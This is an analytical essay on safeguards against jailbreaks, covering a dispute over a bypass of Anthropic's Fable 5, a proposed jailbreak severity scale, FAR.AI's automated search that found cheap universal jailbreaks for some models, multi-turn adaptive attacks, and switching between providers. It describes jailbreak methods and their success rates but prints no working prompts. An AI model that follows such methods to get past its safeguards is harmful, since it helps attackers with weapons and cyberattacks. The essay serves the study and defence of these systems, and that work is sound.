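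The public evidence still favours Anthropic on this bypass. Anthropic named the models it had compared, so other people could check part of its claim, and the researchers who signed the letter said they could get similar results elsewhere. The government has offered mainly assertions. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that the decision "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He referred questions about that evaluation to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

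Accounts of CAISI's view differ. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more. Both statements could be true, since a safeguard can be much stronger than its rivals and still not strong enough for an intelligence agency. Both are second-hand, one from the company that CAISI was testing and the other from an unnamed official defending the government's decision.

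### Two ways to decide that a safeguard has failed

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets answers from within the safety margin, which are unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate because the narrowness limits what an attacker can do. Anthropic is most concerned about the third kind, universal jailbreaks.

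Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, sets out the company's safeguard strategy. Anthropic tries to keep ordinary jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very difficult to find, and monitor users so that it can shut down attacks that succeed. It expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. By this standard, someone can bypass a safeguard at one point without defeating it, and the relevant comparison is with the risk from models the public can already use. Anthropic warned that government recalls over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. That is plausible, since the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

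The government applied a stricter standard but never wrote it down. Sacks came closest to stating it when he said it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports his claim that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused. They say that officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

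A better argument for the government's position than the one Sacks gave is that an early bypass is evidence that the whole safeguard may be weak, even if the answers it produced were harmless. In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick named military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern as the attackers he feared, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If researchers at a partner company got through in days, a state agency with a large staff and several months might get much further. The argument also explains why the government acted against Fable 5 and left less guarded models alone. By Anthropic's own account, no other model could match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws, and only safeguards kept the public from using that ability through Fable 5.

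How much a minor bypass reveals about the rest of a safeguard depends on which requests the developer chose to block. Anthropic had deliberately blocked requests it believed were harmless, as a safety margin. If it had allowed them, as its competitors did, Amazon's researchers would have obtained the same answers and had no bypass to report. A government that treats every breach of such a margin as a failure gives developers a reason to make the margin smaller. This is a serious objection to the government's standard, even if officials were right about this particular case.

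Later tests give limited support to Anthropic's view that a universal jailbreak is hard to find. FAR.AI's search in July found none for Fable 5, but the search did not include the adaptive attacks that a state agency would probably use.

Anthropic's standard has a weakness: it suits biological weapons, where a novice needs many answers, better than hacking, where an attacker may need only one. If a narrow jailbreak reliably revealed unknown flaws in software that millions of companies use, its narrowness would do little to limit the harm. The company's general rule that narrow jailbreaks are of low to moderate severity therefore needs an exception for such cases, and its later scale for scoring jailbreaks includes one.

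The government's use of export controls made its standard harder to assess. Kessler told Congress that no other departments had formally reviewed the letter and that the rules did not require them to. Senator Mark Warner accepted that restrictions on exporting advanced models may sometimes be warranted, but he wanted a transparent process and questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced this decision. The company was already in court with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by AI Village, a security group that helped write the open letter, also accepts that states may regulate their companies but objects to how the government did it.

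### The cost of the new classifier

Anthropic concedes that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders do this work all day, while attackers can use foreign models or ones with published weights. She also expected other American developers to tighten their safeguards to avoid similar treatment.

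If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the classifier it built to block it is hard to justify by expected harm, because blocking a technique that gives attackers nothing new prevents almost no harm and causes honest users some inconvenience. If officials were right, the classifier might be well worth that inconvenience. Anthropic also had another reason to build it, since the government would not otherwise have let the model return.

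Handing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 reduces both the new classifier's harm to defenders and its protection against attackers. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could identify the flaws in Amazon's report, so a blocked user may get much the same answer from it unless its own safeguards also block the request. Defenders lose more on hard problems, where Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8, but attackers would also gain most from Fable 5 on those problems.

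The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is a poor guide to new ones, as are the replayed attacks in Anthropic's biology tests.

### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was, which was part of the trouble. Anthropic has since proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with input from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to find its level.

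| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers' existing tools already do the same thing | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
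| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The scale treats the two kinds of attacker skill separately, which few of the developers' policies do. Capability gain relates to domain expertise and measures whether the output would help a skilled hacker or only a novice. Ease of weaponisation relates to jailbreak skill. The two can vary independently, since a technique that anyone could use might help only novices, and one that only a specialist in language models could operate might produce output that impresses professional hackers.

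Adding the scores makes sense if each point stands for a several-fold increase in risk, because expected harm is a product and adding points then amounts to multiplying risks. Ease and discoverability stand in for how many people could use the jailbreak, capability gain for how much it improves their chances, and breadth for how many targets they could hit. No axis measures the damage to each target, although Anthropic reserves the top capability-gain score for outputs with severe consequences. Without that rule, a jailbreak useful only for attacking hobby websites could score nearly as high as one useful for attacking hospitals.

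Two rules modify the sum. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops there and the finding is CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the total is a floor. The assessor may raise the final level but may never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has already produced something dangerous enough to require a response, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
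- The developer has no quick way to fix it.
- It becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed problems.

The first of these is the exception that Anthropic's treatment of narrow jailbreaks needed. The floor also prevents a developer from calculating a high score and then dismissing it because a recall would be expensive. But the developer can still be too lenient with itself when it scores the axes. Who scores capability gain matters a great deal, because a zero there ends the assessment.

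In the June dispute, for example, Anthropic's account was that the technique in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, which would make it CJS-0 even though Moussouris found it easy. The officials' account was that it gave access to the full abilities of the world's best hacking model, which could have put it at the top of the scale. With the scale, both sides would at least have known to argue about capability gain and to run the test on harder flaws that could have answered the question, though the scale alone would not have settled who was right.

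Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to cripple a power grid or the banking system, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

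Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find this flaw, and assesses the event at different dates.

Anthropic assumes that in December 2021 no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell. An attacker with the jailbreak would have had a way into a vast number of systems whose owners did not know they were exposed, so the capability gain is large and the level is high. Today the same model output would give an attacker no capability gain, because the flaw is public, every scanner detects it, and free software can find it in minutes. The level therefore falls to CJS-0.

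An organisation that never installed the fix for Log4Shell is as exposed as it was in 2021. But the scale measures what the jailbreak adds, and it adds nothing for an attacker who can already run a scanner. A developer that graded its safeguards by the damage a flaw can do would guard information that everybody has. Grading them by uplift would avoid this, but the developer would have to keep checking what everybody has and relax or tighten its safeguards accordingly.

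The hacking scale compares a model with whatever tools exist at the time of assessment, and this moving baseline has a known danger. If three developers in turn release a model slightly better than those already available, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds little, while attackers end up with far better tools than they had at the start. Anthropic avoided this problem in its threshold for novel weapons by always comparing models with the AI of 2023.

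The moving comparison is easier to justify for hacking than for biology. Once a software flaw is widely known, the software's owners can fix it, and a model that helps them fix it quickly makes everybody safer. Nothing comparable happens when instructions for a pathogen become easy to find. But defenders benefit only if they fix their systems before attackers get the same tools, and Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. On that view, strong safeguards against misuse matter most in the first months after a release, which is also when defenders need access to the full model.

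### Choosing the users instead of the requests

One way to give defenders that head start is to let only them use the model's full abilities. Anthropic did this by releasing one model as two products. The public gets Fable 5, with classifiers that block requests for penetration testing and exploits. Vetted organisations get Mythos 5, which will do more of that work. Vetting provides information about who is asking and whether they have a legitimate reason, which the text of a request lacks.

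OpenAI has taken a similar approach. After talks with officials, it first offered three of its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners, though it said it didn't want government access reviews to become the long-term default. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at the Critical level for hacking, but limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers. A presidential order of June 2026 also encourages the practice by proposing a voluntary arrangement in which the government sees advanced models up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" do.

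*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as a shift from controlling the technology to controlling who may use it and for what. Reddie notes that this shift turns private companies into gatekeepers with commercial reasons to be lenient. A developer also cannot enforce such limits unless it knows who its users are, as Anthropic found in June.

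Restricting access changes which attackers a developer has to worry about. Someone who wants to use Fable 5 for hacking has to find a jailbreak, which the safeguards can make very slow. An attacker who wants to use Mythos 5 may not need a jailbreak. They can pose as a legitimate security company, steal a customer's login, or bribe or deceive an employee who already has access. The hours a red team spends on Fable 5 provide no evidence about these ways of gaining access.

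In April 2026, outsiders used information from a data breach to gain unauthorised access to the restricted Mythos model of the time. The same month, some of Anthropic's contractors obtained an access key they should not have had. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the White House acted in June partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had reached Mythos, though it was unclear who had done so or how. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did influence officials, that would help explain why they also suspended Mythos 5, which was never public and which a jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have made easier to reach.

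Restricted access is hard to keep secure, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 organisations each let 50 people use the model, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having their login stolen in a given year. Attackers would then steal about five logins a year. If much better security cut the chance to 1 in 100,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of at least one theft each year. A developer can cancel a stolen login once it notices the theft, and unusual requests may reveal it. But penetration testers routinely make alarming requests, and an attacker who needs to find only one flaw could finish before anyone investigates.

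Vetting an organisation also doesn't vet everybody who works there. The 26 June letter that restored Mythos 5 covered listed organisations and their foreign employees, so the government largely left each organisation to decide which staff to trust. A dishonest employee needs no jailbreak skill and probably has the expertise to use what the model finds.

Anthropic could make leaks rarer by approving fewer organisations, but then fewer defenders would benefit. Moussouris points out that most of the organisations that need help most will never qualify for Mythos 5. A small hospital without a security team is a likely victim, but it probably won't be able to join Project Glasswing. It therefore depends on what Fable 5 will do for it, and on how wide a safety margin Anthropic chooses.

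## Why attacker classes do not stay separate

A developer that follows the graded requirement decides, for each harm, which attackers its safeguards must stop and which it will let through. This works only if the attackers it means to stop cannot easily do what the others do. But a weak attacker can borrow a strong attacker's jailbreak, use software to find one, reuse one made for a milder harm, or take the request to another company's model.

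### Borrowed jailbreaks

Finding a jailbreak can take an expert days, while using one may take no skill at all. Suppose the developer in the invented scam example stops casual and persistent scammers and accepts a loss of $100,000 a year to skilled ones. If a skilled scammer posts a jailbreak and all the others use it, the loss returns to $102.1 million a year. If the developer blocks it after a week, the loss for that week is about $2 million. That is far better, but still 20 times what the developer had been willing to accept for the whole year. (The sum exaggerates a little, since not every scammer would find the post at once.)

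For pathogens, a jailbreak that reaches a few trained people could matter more than one that reaches thousands of novices. Borrowing a jailbreak doesn't provide domain expertise, but a virologist already has that expertise and may lack only the jailbreak.

The best reply is that developers can find and block shared jailbreaks quickly, as Anthropic tries to do by watching forums and black markets. Some evidence suggests this works. When Timm and colleagues built their jailbreaks for FAR.AI, they adapted public ones instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared ones. But the idea behind a jailbreak often still works after a developer has blocked its wording. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that a person could find the components of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes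 with a search engine.

A patch also protects only the models of the company that makes it. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Mindgard got such images out of Grok with a jailbreak that had already worked on ChatGPT.

Developers have even less chance of finding methods that people teach one another in private. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the jihadist group Boko Haram has used AI models to troubleshoot explosives, and its cells train one another in jailbreaking. A recruit to such a group doesn't need to be good at jailbreaking. The group never has to post its methods publicly, so a developer has to notice the jailbreak in use.

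### Jailbreaks found by software

Software can now do much of the searching, as FAR.AI's study of July 2026 showed. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online communities, and wrote software to combine them. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI tried the 1,500 combinations described earlier, of which 1,000 were random and 500 were chosen by one experienced red-teamer. The study's five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

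Each combination had to pass three rounds to count as a universal jailbreak in a domain. It had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on 75% of the domain's full set of 72. Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
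|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Probably over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Probably over $14,000, if one exists |

An attacker with this software would need a little money and patience to break Grok 4.5, but almost no jailbreak skill. The expert's higher success rate came mostly from exploiting the same weak points that random search had found.

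This complicates the graded requirement, which for lesser harms accepts a safeguard that stops unskilled attackers but not experts. In FAR.AI's test, two of the four models failed against both kinds of search and two resisted both, so none fit that description. The gap between attackers reappears only with stronger ones, such as the professionals on Davies' team, who have got past every system they tested.

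The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. A search that finds no jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

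The largest omission is attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so leaving them out overstates the robustness of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more than that of the other models.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* gives an idea of how much attackers can gain by adapting. Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker built on earlier replies. In conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. The ranking of the models also changed. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8%. These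 figures count individual successes against older models, and a universal jailbreak is much harder to find.

People's skill at adapting is also being built into software. The security company Gray Swan runs a site where about 15,000 people compete to break AI models. It uses their attempts to train an automated attacker called Shade, which keeps probing a system in different ways, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan works for developers, but its method shows that one person can run a program that draws on what thousands learned by practice.

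Developers can run the same programs before release. Timm and colleagues argue that weaknesses that automated search finds easily are also easy to patch. Attackers, unlike developers, have to send conspicuous requests to a company that may be watching, and may lose many accounts before anything works. This reply seems right about low-effort, random search, because two companies have built safeguards that withstand it. But this took them more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a developer that starts when its model becomes dangerous will not have safeguards ready in time.

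### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Software can supply domain expertise as well as jailbreak skill, and the evidence for this is strongest in hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

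Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used and the choice between a chat window and a coding tool predicted it no better. High scores went to people who used Claude for hands-on work inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used it to spread from one machine to others averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

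Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. By orchestration they mean connecting a model to other tools so that it carries out many stages of an attack by itself. Their main example is an espionage group that scored 100 after breaking into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used, but Claude carried out much of the attack instead of just giving advice.

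If this is right, a tier such as "low-skilled hackers" is a poor guide to what its members can do. In the five-tier scales described earlier, the lower tiers are expected to stick to simple attacks, but Guru and colleagues saw low- and mid-skilled people move into live operations during the year. The share of accounts with a medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. A developer could still use tiers, but it would have to count an attacker's tools as part of the attacker's strength. For example, it could define a tier as "amateurs with the best attack software available for download" rather than just "amateurs".

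The evidence about orchestration is weaker than the evidence about skill. ATT&CK has no entries for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues could not count it across the 832 accounts, and the conclusion rests mostly on one group. Somebody in that group also had to build the software, which itself takes skill. The link between hands-on work and high scores may also be partly a result of how the score is calculated, because it rises with the model's contribution.

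Guru and colleagues studied only people who got caught. If the most skilled attackers are also the best at hiding, the sample lacks the people who might show that skill matters. It also includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%. Although their results are good evidence that unskilled people can be dangerous, they only weakly support the claim that skilled people are no more dangerous.

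A defender of grading could reply that a developer doesn't need to know how skilled anyone is, because it can respond to what people do. Anthropic has done this since the analysis by adding detectors for the behaviour that went with high scores. This helps with monitoring after release, but before release a developer still has to imagine an attacker and decide which tools to give the red team.

### Jailbreaks that work on more than one harm

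A developer that guards only lightly against minor harms accepts that people will find jailbreaks for them. Some of those jailbreaks may also work on graver harms, because the same refusal training often has to cover both. For example, people could find a trick that makes a model less likely to refuse in general while asking for an insulting poem, then use it to ask about nerve agents.

FAR.AI found that jailbreaks can work across domains. Most of the jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one of the five domains tested, but many of the expert's worked in three or more. All five domains involve grave harm, so the study did not test whether a jailbreak for scams would also work for pathogens. Its results are still a reason to check the other domains when a jailbreak succeeds in one.

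The best response is to give the gravest harms their own safeguards. A classifier guard for biology can block a dangerous answer however the user got the main model to write it, so a failure of refusal training need not expose every domain. Grok 4.5 seems to be an example. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in biology, but many in the other four domains. Its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had ten in biology when the expert chose the combinations. FAR.AI blurs this difference in its launch post by claiming that $58 was enough for an attack that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested".

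The zero for biology is less certain than it looks, because the automated graders missed about a third of the biology answers that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The graders probably missed borderline answers more often than blatant ones, and they detected ten universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, so the improvement is probably real, though it may be smaller than a drop from ten to zero.

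Even with separate safeguards, attackers can practise on a lightly guarded harm. They can refine a method on requests that nobody monitors closely and then use it to ask about a pathogen, leaving fewer failed attempts for the developer to notice. The developer can reduce this risk with fairly little effort by testing every jailbreak it learns of, including those for trivial harms, on questions about the gravest harms. It should treat any jailbreak that gets even partial answers to those questions as a jailbreak for a grave harm, and can leave those that produce only insults for later.

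### The weakest provider

An attacker who gets a refusal from one company can try the next. In its launch post, FAR.AI describes this as a race that ends when the attacker gives up, draws enough attention to get caught, or finds a model that complies. For lesser harms, finding a model that complies can be easy. In the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), 2% of adversarial attempts succeeded against Anthropic's model and 62% against Google's Gemini.

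A careful developer gains less from stricter safeguards when attackers can switch to a competitor. In the earlier example, stopping skilled pathogen attackers averted $10 million of expected loss a year and cost $3 million. If four-fifths of them can get the same help from a competitor, the safeguards avert only $2 million, which is less than they cost. The same safeguards would be worth the cost at the last company that still helps these attackers, because an attacker it refuses has nowhere else to go. The most valuable improvements may therefore be at the companies that have done the least, which also bear little of the harm themselves.

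FAR.AI's answer is the uniform minimum mentioned earlier, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. It requires only defences that other developers already use, so a company can't easily argue that compliance is impossible. It leaves out adaptive attacks, so meeting it does not make a model secure. It also doesn't cover scams or other lesser harms.

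FAR.AI showed the companies an unredacted version of the study before publication so they could correct mistakes and fix weaknesses. None of the companies appears to have replied publicly, and FAR.AI does not appear to have published a second round of results by December 2026.

Other rankings differ on which company is weakest. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts xAI's newer Grok 4.7 just above Claude Opus 5, while 0DIN's *LLM rankings* shows more attacks succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (36%) than against Grok 4.20 (34%) or Gemini 3.5 Flash (18%). These rankings don't refute FAR.AI's results, because they cover different models and attacks, but they suggest that no single company is weakest for every purpose, and an attacker who tries several models will benefit from the differences.

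Newer results point to a wider gap between closed models and those with published weights. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a tracker of AI hazards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models with published weights were generally easier to manipulate, and that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Most of the reported manipulation figures concern instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads. These figures don't update FAR.AI's ranking, because a user seeking harmful help is a different problem.

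Strict safeguards are still justified when attackers can switch models, as long as the models are not interchangeable. An attacker who leaves the strongest model for a weaker one loses the extra help the strongest would have given, so a developer has most reason to guard the abilities that no competitor offers. Each refusal also delays the attacker and gives another company a chance to notice them. At present, though, one company may not know what another has seen. RAND (2026) recommends that companies and governments share warning signs, because several requests that each look harmless may form a clear pattern together.

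### Models with published weights

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* (December 2025) calls the safeguards on models with published weights trivial to remove. It criticises the Chinese company DeepSeek for releasing a model close to the best American ones without reporting any safety tests. Developers also can't recall a model once its weights are published. Distributors withdrew the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 after researchers discovered it could produce sexual images of children, but copies still circulate.

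FAR.AI's study unintentionally demonstrates the problem. FAR.AI wrote many of its harmful test requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public. Closed models often refused to rate the requests, so the researchers switched to open ones. They also used DeepSeek's answers to make the lists of harmful details that graders looked for. For these requests, a jailbreak of Grok or Gemini counted as a success if it got about half the details that a freely available model had already supplied. Closed models may give more accurate answers, but FAR.AI didn't check this.

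If a model with published weights gives an attacker the same help, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model averts almost no harm. But the best closed models have been ahead of open ones, so their safeguards delay attackers until an equally capable open model appears. Transformer described the December 2025 DeepSeek model as probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and reported few known concrete cases of serious harm from the company's models. Even a few months' delay can be valuable if people use it to fix software or prepare for an outbreak, but it is much less valuable if they assume the safeguard has solved the problem.

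Once an open model can give dangerous help, the remaining defences must work against people whose conversations no developer can see. RAND's strategy against biological attacks combines nine measures, including safeguards for open models, checks on buyers of weapon materials, and faster responses to outbreaks. RAND still distinguishes between attackers. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, while a state or well-funded group may be easier to deter by raising the cost of an attack or the chance of being caught. A novice using someone else's jailbreak or an unguarded model would still have to get the materials. RAND warns that some of these defences will take years to build and that several will lose their effect if the United States acts alone.
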